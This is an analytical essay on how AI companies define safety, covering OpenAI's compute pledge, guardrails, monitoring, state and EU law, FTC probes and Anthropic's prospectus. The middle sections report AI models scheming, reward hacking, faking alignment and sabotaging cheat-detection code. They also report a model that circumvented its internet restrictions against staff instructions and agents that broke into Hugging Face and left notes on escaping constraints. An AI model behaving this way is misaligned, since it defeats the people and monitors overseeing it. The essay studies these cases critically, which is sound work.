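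The monitoring is still substantial catastrophic-risk work, since it looks for agents that steal data, break into systems or try to defeat safeguards. It would clearly count under Kwon's version of the promise. There is some case for counting it under the original too, because Sutskever and Leike expected other teams to take new methods through to deployment. OpenAI also said it was moving safety and alignment work to its newly secured research systems first, which is a higher priority than Kahn's sources described in 2024.

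Another version of the promise may have stayed online long after the team had gone. In May 2026 the monitoring service ConductAtlas recorded an OpenAI page on safety standards that still described a Superalignment team and a commitment of "20% of our compute". ConductAtlas' *Superalignment Research Commitment* notes that the page did not define how OpenAI measures compute, what period the commitment covers or how anyone could verify it. This is a third party's copy, and OpenAI may have forgotten to update an old page. If the copy is accurate, the page kept the original purpose, which Kwon and Altman had widened, but no longer limited the promise to compute that OpenAI had already secured.

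In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI announced a grant of exactly $7.5 million for independent researchers. It also wrote that it invests "heavily" in its own alignment and safety research, but that description is too vague for readers to check against the promised 20 percent of computing power.

### What OpenAI would have to disclose

OpenAI could settle most of this by publishing one page of figures. It would need to state how much compute it had secured by July 5, 2023, and whether that included contracts for future capacity. It would also need to state how much it had used each year since on aligning systems much smarter than people, and give separate figures for each other kind of safety work, such as content filters, protections for teenagers and the monitoring of agents.

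The hard part would be deciding which work belongs on which line. A company that counted all its training on human feedback as "alignment", for example, could reach 20 percent without doing anything new. OpenAI would therefore have to publish its rules for classifying work, and someone outside the company would have to check a sample of projects against them.

Protecting trade secrets is a weak reason for OpenAI to refuse. It could publish each line as a percentage of the 2023 base, and competitors would learn less about its size from those percentages than from the capacity figures Friar has already given.

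The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI still has time to keep the original promise, however much compute it has used so far. In the first invented example, a company that had provided nothing for three years could provide all 80 units in the fourth by using about 3 percent of that year's capacity. But Sutskever and Leike hoped to have solved the problem by the end of the four years, and compute provided only in the last few months would do little to help meet that goal.

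## Whether product guardrails reduce catastrophic risk

AI companies argue that the filters and refusals in a chatbot also make a catastrophe less likely. They say a company learns to control stronger systems by releasing weaker ones, and can use many of the same methods on both. If they are right, it would matter much less that OpenAI widened its 20 percent promise to cover these guardrails.

### Learning from each release

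The clearest statement of the argument is OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, which appeared by early March 2025. OpenAI writes that it used to picture artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to one that changes the world. A company that expects such a jump can only practise for it, so it should treat today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to call for. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early language model it initially withheld for fear of misuse.

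OpenAI now expects a series of systems, each more useful than the last, and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Releasing a model, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment when done in successive steps, lets the company learn how people misuse the model and where it fails, and gives everyone else time to adjust. An earlier statement, *Our approach to AI safety*, makes much the same case just before a passage on protecting children.

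This argument has considerable merit. Nobody could have listed in advance all the ways people would misuse ChatGPT, and a company that has never run a popular product has no experience of stopping large numbers of determined people from breaking one. But the argument depends on weak systems failing in much the same ways as strong ones, and OpenAI partly concedes that they may not. It says it is cautious about assuming "alignment by default", and calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

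Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of using the document to rewrite its history. According to Fortune (2025), he thought it inclined OpenAI to release a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. That standard would be hard to meet for a danger nobody has seen yet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, called the document strong given its assumptions, but disagreed with several of them.

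### Biological weapons and cyberattacks

The argument works best for misuse, where some product guardrails, such as filters on questions about pathogens, are aimed directly at mass harm.

OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini describes a test of such a filter. Testers spent about a thousand hours trying to get dangerous biological help from the models and flagged 309 conversations as unsafe. OpenAI then found that its monitoring model would have blocked 305 of them, or 98.7 percent. OpenAI warned that the test did not include attackers who try something new after the filter blocks them, and said it relied on human monitoring to deal with those.

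Filters work alongside refusals. OpenAI compares this layering to aerospace and nuclear power, where several defences all have to fail before an accident happens. If a model refuses 90 percent of dangerous requests and a filter catches 95 percent of the rest, one request in 200 gets through. But a request that gets past the model may be more likely than most to get past the filter too. If the filter catches only half of the requests that the model doesn't refuse, one in 20 gets through, ten times as many.

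The record on cyberattacks gives some support to the idea of learning in steps. OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards with each launch since February 2026, when it first treated a model as having High cyber capability. It tests new models against jailbreaks that people found in earlier ones. It also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from accounts that look risky, and extended its monitoring of those accounts across separate conversations. This experience probably contributed to Astra's higher refusal rate on cyber jailbreak tests.

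It is harder to say how many attacks these refusals prevent, because a refusal prevents an attack only if the attacker can't get equally good help elsewhere. Someone whom ChatGPT refuses to help may find the same help in a textbook or another company's model. Models that anyone can download are a particular problem because a malicious user can retrain them, as OpenAI acknowledges in its 2025 document.

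Researchers can run human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments that estimate how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, found that none had run such trials on the flagship models it assessed. So although guardrails very probably reduce the risk of catastrophic misuse, there is no good measurement of how much.

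Learning from releases also has a limit here. A company can learn from many clumsy attempts to get help with a virus, but a successful one could cause catastrophic harm before the company learns anything from it.

### Training a model not to act covertly

Filters on users' requests do less to prevent loss of control, because the danger comes from the model and may not depend on what anyone asks it. The question is whether the training that makes a product behave well also produces a system that people can control. OpenAI's terminology makes it easy to assume that it does. In a 2025 document, the company counts AI as misaligned if it departs from "relevant human values, instructions, goals, or intent", so teaching a chatbot to follow instructions counts as alignment under that definition.

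The best evidence for the companies comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study that OpenAI published in September 2025 with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. Deliberative alignment teaches a model a set of written rules and trains it to reason about them before it acts. OpenAI first used the method with rules on matters such as which requests to refuse. In the study, Schoen and colleagues wrote new rules that told the model not to deceive people or act covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test.

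They then measured how often the models behaved covertly in 26 evaluations, with more than 180 simulated environments, that they had designed to be very different from the training.

| Model | Before the training | After the training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13 percent | 0.4 percent |
| o4-mini | 8.7 percent | 0.3 percent |

A thirtyfold reduction is impressive, and it shows that a technique from product safety can help with a problem much closer to loss of control. But OpenAI had already used this method to train o3 to follow its content rules, and the model still acted covertly 13 percent of the time. The good behaviour it had learned for the product did not carry over, so OpenAI got the improvement by using the method again for a different purpose.

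Schoen and colleagues also found that the models often noted in their written reasoning that somebody might be testing them. Covert behaviour fell when the researchers increased this awareness and rose when they reduced it. Some of the reduction may therefore come from models that recognise a test and behave accordingly. The study did not address the hardest case, a model that already has its own aims and pretends to be aligned to protect them.

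### Good behaviour that stays in the chat

Two months later, Anthropic published evidence to the contrary. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing the task properly. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training programme where cheating was possible.

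The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had trained. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to be aligned. In one test, the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, and it tried to sabotage the code 12 percent of the time.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the model ordinary safety training on human feedback, using prompts that resembled chatbot conversations. Afterwards the model behaved well in conversational tests but kept misbehaving when it worked as an agent on longer tasks. A company that ran only the conversational tests would have thought the problem was solved.

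This experiment comes close to testing the companies' argument directly, and the result goes against it. The setup was artificial because the researchers deliberately gave the model information about cheating, so the 12 percent rate is a poor guide to how often products do this. The finding about chat training applies more widely because companies use the same kind of training on their products.

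The remedies are more encouraging for the companies. The researchers could prevent the wider misbehaviour by stopping the cheating or by including more varied situations in the safety training. Oddly, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable also reduced the misbehaviour, by 75 to 90 percent. The model still cheated, but it apparently no longer learned to connect cheating with being a bad actor in general. So training on human feedback can help with agents if it covers the situations they will face.

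### What a long-running model taught OpenAI

OpenAI found a similar gap during internal use of one of its models. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work alone for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI let some employees use it under monitoring, then paused access after seeing unwanted behaviour that its existing tests hadn't caught.

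In one case, staff told the model to post its results only on an internal channel. The public benchmark it was working on had instructions to post results on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in the restrictions meant to keep it off the internet. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen the model's idea and used it in their own entries.

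Many of OpenAI's guardrails checked one action at a time, but a long series of acceptable actions can add up to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews the model's whole sequence of actions and can pause the model. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious breach over the next several weeks.

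OpenAI concludes that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". It did show the value of trying a model with a few people who watch it closely, but it is weaker evidence for releasing chatbots to the public, because years of experience with chatbots had not prepared OpenAI to test a model that kept going. The document is dated July 20, 2026, the same month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

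That attack also suggests that product guardrails can help prevent loss of control. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, they would have worked against the company's own agents. But they were applied to the public version of the model and not the version inside the laboratory, so a company that learns by releasing products still has to control each model before releasing it.

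### Astra's results

OpenAI designed a new test based on the attack. It put the hardest tasks from the evaluation where the attack happened into a simulated environment and checked whether a model would attack the security systems around it instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56 percent of tests, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards its products normally have, so the figures describe how the models behave on their own.

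In a separate test, an automatic reviewer rejected an action Astra proposed, and Astra never tried to get round the decision. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

These results are more useful than refusal scores to anyone worried about loss of control, because they concern agents that exceed their authority. But OpenAI was testing its own model. The true rate of misbehavior may also be above zero even when the score is zero, since a model that misbehaved 3 percent of the time would have about a 5 percent chance of passing all of 100 independent tests. Astra is also less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the flags in the simulation depended partly on that reasoning,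 Astra may have improved by less than half.

OpenAI has also changed some of its alignment evaluations. According to the system card's revision log, the company noted the changes on September 22, less than three weeks after the launch, and added Astra's results on the new versions.

Progress on one model doesn't necessarily carry over to the next, either. A few weeks after OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was reportedly more deceptive. Tests caught the problem before release, which is how iterative deployment is supposed to work, but the lessons from Astra had not been enough to prevent it.

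OpenAI also introduced a product guardrail against loss of control when it released Astra. When customers use Astra as an agent, a monitor checks its reasoning and actions and can stop it if it seems to be exceeding its authority. OpenAI already used a similar system internally. It does not want to rely on such monitors permanently, and says it aims to make future models so well aligned that they never trigger one.

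### Safety scores that rise with ability

A company can also appear to make progress on safety just by building a more capable model. Dan Hendrycks, who had once answered Scholl's complaint about safetywashing with a questionnaire, later co-wrote *Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether scores on safety benchmarks mostly measured general ability.

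1. They collected 26 chat models' scores on twelve benchmarks of ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put the scores on a common scale.
2. They calculated the weighted combination of the twelve scores on which the models differed most, a technique called principal component analysis. This one number captured about 71 percent of the variation among the models, and they used it as each model's capability score.
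3. They ranked the models by capability and again by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed.

Ren and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with Spearman's correlation. For *n* models with no ties, it is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 100 percent if the rankings are identical, −100 percent if one is the reverse of the other, and around zero if they are unrelated. They treated anything below 40 percent as low. As an example of a high correlation, the ability benchmarks averaged 67.5 percent with the capability score or one another's results. They adjusted every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model.

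| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2 percent |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2 percent |
| Giving answers of the kind people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7 percent |
| Fairness in decisions such as loan approvals | Discrim-Eval | 33.2 percent |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4 percent |
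| Ethical conduct in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9 percent |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8 percent |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5 percent |

About half of the benchmarks mostly tracked capability. A company could raise its score on any of these by training a larger model, then announce the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues accuse Google DeepMind of doing something similar by reporting results from part of a bias test as a safety measure. Scores on that part had a 76.8 percent correlation with capability, and the test's creators had included it only for comparison.

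The results support guardrails more than the paper's title suggests. More capable models were not better at resisting jailbreaks, so a company that improved on this achieved something that making its model larger would not have. The bottom row also shows that more capable models know more that would help someone make a weapon, so a company has to keep improving its guardrails just to keep the risk where it was.

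A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. A model that makes fewer false claims may be safer in a hospital, even if it would probably have improved without any safety research. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark predicts anything about catastrophe, and Ren and colleagues say that it doesn't guarantee quality. The models they tested are now very old for the field, and they advised researchers to repeat the measurement as training methods changed.

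Newer work has mostly turned to a different gap, between how safe a model appears in tests and how safe it is in real use. *Safety Washing*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, uses the term to mean that current tests systematically overestimate real-world safety. It describes five ways this happens, finds evidence for each in earlier studies, and proposes criteria for auditors. The paper offers a framework but no new correlations, so it doesn't show whether the 2024 figures still hold.

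Other researchers are testing agents directly. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that leading models differ greatly in how they behave when working on their own, and that models anyone can download do worst. Given Anthropic's finding about chat training, testing agents seems a better way to look for signs of loss of control than asking a chatbot more questions.

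### Grades for present and future harm

The Future of Life Institute grades companies separately for current harms and for existential safety, so its index can help show whether companies that do well on one also do well on the other. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts reviewed 37 indicators in six areas. They relied mainly on public documents, news reports and test results that the institute collected by June 3. Five companies also answered its questionnaire. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond.

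Each expert graded the areas they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. They judged companies against a fixed standard, not against one another. The institute converted the letter grades into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them.

| Company | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D |
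| Alibaba Cloud | C- | F |
| Z.ai | C- | F |
| Meta | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | D- | F |
| xAI | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

No company scored higher on existential safety than on current harms. The same three companies lead both columns, so the two kinds of work seem somewhat related, perhaps because these companies have more staff and money for both. But Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai failed on existential safety despite getting a C- for current harms. Companies also got only Ds and Fs for existential safety in the previous edition (Kulp, 2025).

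The grades don't show whether guardrails reduce catastrophic risk, because the columns measure different things. For current harms, the experts looked at models' safety benchmark scores, privacy, watermarking, military use, and companies' responses to serious incidents. One reviewer dismissed good benchmark scores as "basic functionality". For existential safety, the experts looked at companies' plans for controlling very advanced systems, monitoring of models used internally, technical research, and support for outside researchers. A company could have excellent guardrails and still fail on existential safety because it had published no plan.

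One reviewer argued that the largest harms so far, including suicides and cyberattacks, came from alignment that worked "too well", because the models had flattered users or done what criminals asked. Another accused companies of "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. Others thought that even the leading companies' plans for existential safety were "entirely inadequate". One said that "detection is not prevention" and objected to relying on methods that look for problems inside a model.

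There are good reasons to treat the grades as informed opinion. The institute can't verify what companies report about themselves and admits that it can't always tell whether a company does little or just discloses little. Mistral, which came last, complained that the framework doesn't suit its approach of releasing models for anyone to download, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that his staff had contacted Mistral "many, many times". The evidence also predates the attack on Hugging Face and the release of Astra.

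The institute also has its own position, since it exists to reduce large-scale risks from technology and publishes the index partly to put reputational pressure on companies. Tegmark told Axios that voluntary promises do not make AI safe enough, Seoul Shinmun reported (Min, 2026). One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with this policy, but the indicator is in the information sharing area and doesn't affect either column of the table.

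## Definitions that bind companies in law

A chief executive can choose what "safety" means in one interview and change the meaning in the next. A few laws limit that choice by defining the danger, and others by letting regulators or investors challenge misleading claims.

### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California's Senate Bill 53 became law in September 2025. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a company's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in share prices doesn't count. The incident must also involve a model doing one of these things:

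- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The legislature excluded risks from information that people can already find in much the same form outside an AI model. It also excluded lawful federal government activity, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm.

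This definition covers much less than "safety" does in company documents. It excludes hate speech, factual errors and a chatbot's effect on a distressed teenager. Even a hundred suicides linked to one chatbot would probably fall outside it, because each would count as a separate incident. It also excludes some misuse. The cyberattack clause probably wouldn't apply if a criminal directed every step of an attack and a model only wrote the code, because a person was supervising. But the law covers much smaller disasters than OpenAI's own framework, in which severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

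SB 53 also restricts what companies say. A developer of a frontier model, which the law defines as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and not mislead people about whether they do. The bans don't apply to statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

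Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which applies only to the larger developers and is at most $1 million per violation. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The penalty is tiny for these companies. Anthropic, for example, had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, or about $1 million every 16 minutes. A public finding that Anthropic had misled people about bioweapons would probably cost it far more in lost customers.

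### Three sentences by a chief executive

Suppose a chief executive says in public: "Our models are safe," "Our model cannot help make a bioweapon," and "We put safety first."

The sentence about bioweapons is the easiest to test. Investigators could try to get help with bioweapons from the model, or ask for the company's own test results, and one success would disprove the claim that the model "cannot" give such help. The executive might reply that the model had only repeated what was in textbooks, which the definition excludes. The attorney general would then have to show that the help went further. The executive would have trouble using the good-faith exception if the company's own tests had found failures, as OpenAI's test of its biology filter did in 2025. Reporting what the tests found would be safer for the executive than saying "cannot".

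The meaning of "our models are safe" depends on the context. If an executive says it in answer to a question about losing control of AI, listeners would reasonably take it as a claim about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general could compare it with the company's internal assessments. In an advertisement for a homework helper, it probably isn't about catastrophic risk. The executive could also say that "safe" meant "safe enough", as it does to engineers, and the dispute would then be over whether the company had good evidence that the risk was tolerable.

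The statement "We put safety first" is probably too vague to make an executive legally liable. It doesn't specify which kind of safety, or what safety comes ahead of. The executive would face more legal risk after adding a claim that people could check, such as that the company had never released a model before finishing its tests.

The ban covers misleading statements as well as false ones, so it might apply to substitution, such as when an executive answers a question about bioweapons with a true figure about hate speech. That answer may give a misleading impression of catastrophic risk. The case would be hard to win, because the attorney general would have to show that the figure amounted to a statement about that risk.

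The ban also gives executives a reason to be vague, because a precise claim about bioweapons is far more likely to turn out to be wrong than "we put safety first", and an executive who avoids the subject can't mislead anyone about it. SB 53 limits this problem by requiring the larger developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new frontier model.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

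In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model with High cyber capability. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards to keep such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The group said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards (Fortune, 2026).

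OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and that it had tried to clarify this in the safety report released with the model.

That may be what OpenAI always meant. But SB 53 lets a company decide much of what its framework says and then requires the company to follow it, so ambiguous wording makes the promise harder to enforce. A clarification on the day of release is also weak evidence of what the company had promised beforehand. The Midas Project could only accuse OpenAI, because it cannot seek the penalty in court.

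OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026, a month after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company said the law should go further. One expert thought OpenAI might want both to prevent a catastrophe and to hinder its competitors.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Lawmakers then agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul on amendments that brought the act much closer to California's law. Developers must still report incidents sooner in New York, within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

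The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk", which includes serious effects on public health, public security and fundamental rights. Companies can sign a code of practice to show how they meet their duties under the act. Under the code's safety and security chapter, signatories must always assess four named systemic risks and look for others.

| | California | New York | European Union |
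|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Close to California's, after the amendments | No fixed number |
| Named dangers | Weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised cyberattacks and other serious crimes, evading control | Close to California's, after the amendments | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation |
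| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher |

The EU's list includes harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion risk that OpenAI dropped from its framework in 2025. Because OpenAI signed the code, it has to assess this danger for European regulators even though its own policy no longer tracks it as catastrophic. But the code, like SB 53, largely lets companies decide how much risk is acceptable.

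### Deceptive claims and mere praise

American consumer law doesn't define safety, but it covers false claims about any kind of safety that matters to a buyer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices. Under its policy since 1983, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and to affect their decisions, even if the company didn't intend to deceive them. A company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it.

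The FTC generally ignores obvious exaggeration, which lawyers call puffery, but context can turn such praise into a factual claim. Pizza Hut sued Papa John's over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." In 2000, a federal appeals court found that the slogan was only opinion by itself, but misleading alongside advertisements that compared the two chains' sauce and dough. Pizza Hut still lost, because it hadn't shown that the claim influenced customers.

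By the same reasoning, "We put safety first" is probably puffery on a billboard, but less clearly so above a chart of test results. "Our models are safe" could be deceptive in an advertisement to parents if the company knew that its chatbot often failed with teenagers. The sentence about bioweapons is the most exact, but it fits consumer law worst because lying about them might not change what anyone buys. Consumer law is most useful for claims about user protection and product reliability, which SB 53 doesn't cover.

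### The FTC and the states

According to The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), the FTC confirmed on September 30, 2026, that it was investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, over alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers. The next day, Keith's *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (2026) reported that the agency had not said whether it had found any violations.

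The FTC has since sent both companies civil subpoenas. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* cites an unnamed source who said the agency wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, and some marketing materials. The source also said it planned to seek testimony from top executives. If the source is right, the FTC will be able to compare what the companies advertised with what their staff knew.

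State attorneys general went further in August, telling OpenAI in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that it may have violated state and federal law, including consumer protection law. They cited a report that an agent had left notes on how agents could escape OpenAI's constraints. Consumer protection law fits this case poorly because the victim of the attack was another company rather than a person who had relied on a promise about ChatGPT.

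Eight attorneys general later sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, Engadget reports. In its own complaint, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices despite knowing that ChatGPT was dangerous. It also asks the court to hold Sam Altman personally liable. The courts may reject these accusations, but the threat of personal liability could affect how an executive talks about safety much more than a $1 million fine paid by the company.

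### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published the prospectus for its share offering, part of its S-1 filing, on October 26, 2026. The Securities and Exchange Commission declared the registration effective on November 18, and Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each the same day (Anthropic, 2026). Under federal law, buyers can sue over a material misstatement or omission in the final registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them, whereas investors who sue over a speech usually have to prove intent or recklessness. The company's directors and the officers who signed the registration statement can also be liable for what it says.

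These rules encourage companies to list every danger they can think of, because a warning protects them if the danger occurs. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the risk factors in Anthropic's filing run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. The warnings are therefore not admissions, but they are still unusual. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, write that few public companies, if any, have suggested to investors that their technology could cause human extinction.

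"Safety" has more than one meaning even where companies are legally liable for what they say. Anthropic warns of "safety incidents" that could damage its reputation. In an earlier draft that Wang and Soni reviewed, it wrote that models may notice when they are being evaluated, which limits its ability to assess "model safety". That concern is mainly about loss of control. Anthropic also wrote in that draft that it believed "the market will reward" reliable, trustworthy and secure systems, the same commercial argument Daniela Amodei made to WIRED.

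Anthropic's use of "alignment" is closer to the researchers'. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* says that the company uses "misaligned behavior" to describe models acting against a user's intent, for example by gaining access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic also warns that models might resist shutdown.

Anthropic writes that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society if not developed and deployed responsibly". It says that it works to reduce these risks but that "there can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and can't guarantee that its safeguards will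 be adequate.

Dario Amodei had sounded more certain at the United Nations Security Council in September, when he said Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make sure that each new system it released was "actually safe". The two statements are compatible, since a company can try to make sure of something and fail, but only the investors were told that Anthropic might fail. The draft prospectus also described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier, so slowing down would put Anthropic's position there at risk.

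Amodei's descriptions of the danger are closer to the filing's. He said in September that he believed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it poorly. In the filing, too, the danger depends on bad management. He was more hopeful in a video for investors, saying that doing this right could create an "age of miracles", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). A court would probably treat that as optimism rather than a promise.

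Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary problem, and plays down the danger "quite a lot". He is right that the sentence on catastrophe is passive, and it doesn't say who might develop or deploy AI irresponsibly. His claim that Anthropic plays down the danger is harder to accept in full. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the company also warned that AI might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", and few companies would volunteer that about their main product.

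Investors would most want to know how likely a catastrophe is, but the prospectus phrase "could pose" is true whether the chance is 0.1 percent or 50 percent. The State of AI quotes Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade above 10 percent and said the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

The filing is more useful for checking executives' public reassurances. In it, Anthropic warns that people could exploit its models to develop weapons and might get around its filters and monitoring. An Anthropic executive who told the public that Claude "cannot help make a bioweapon" would contradict the company's prospectus.
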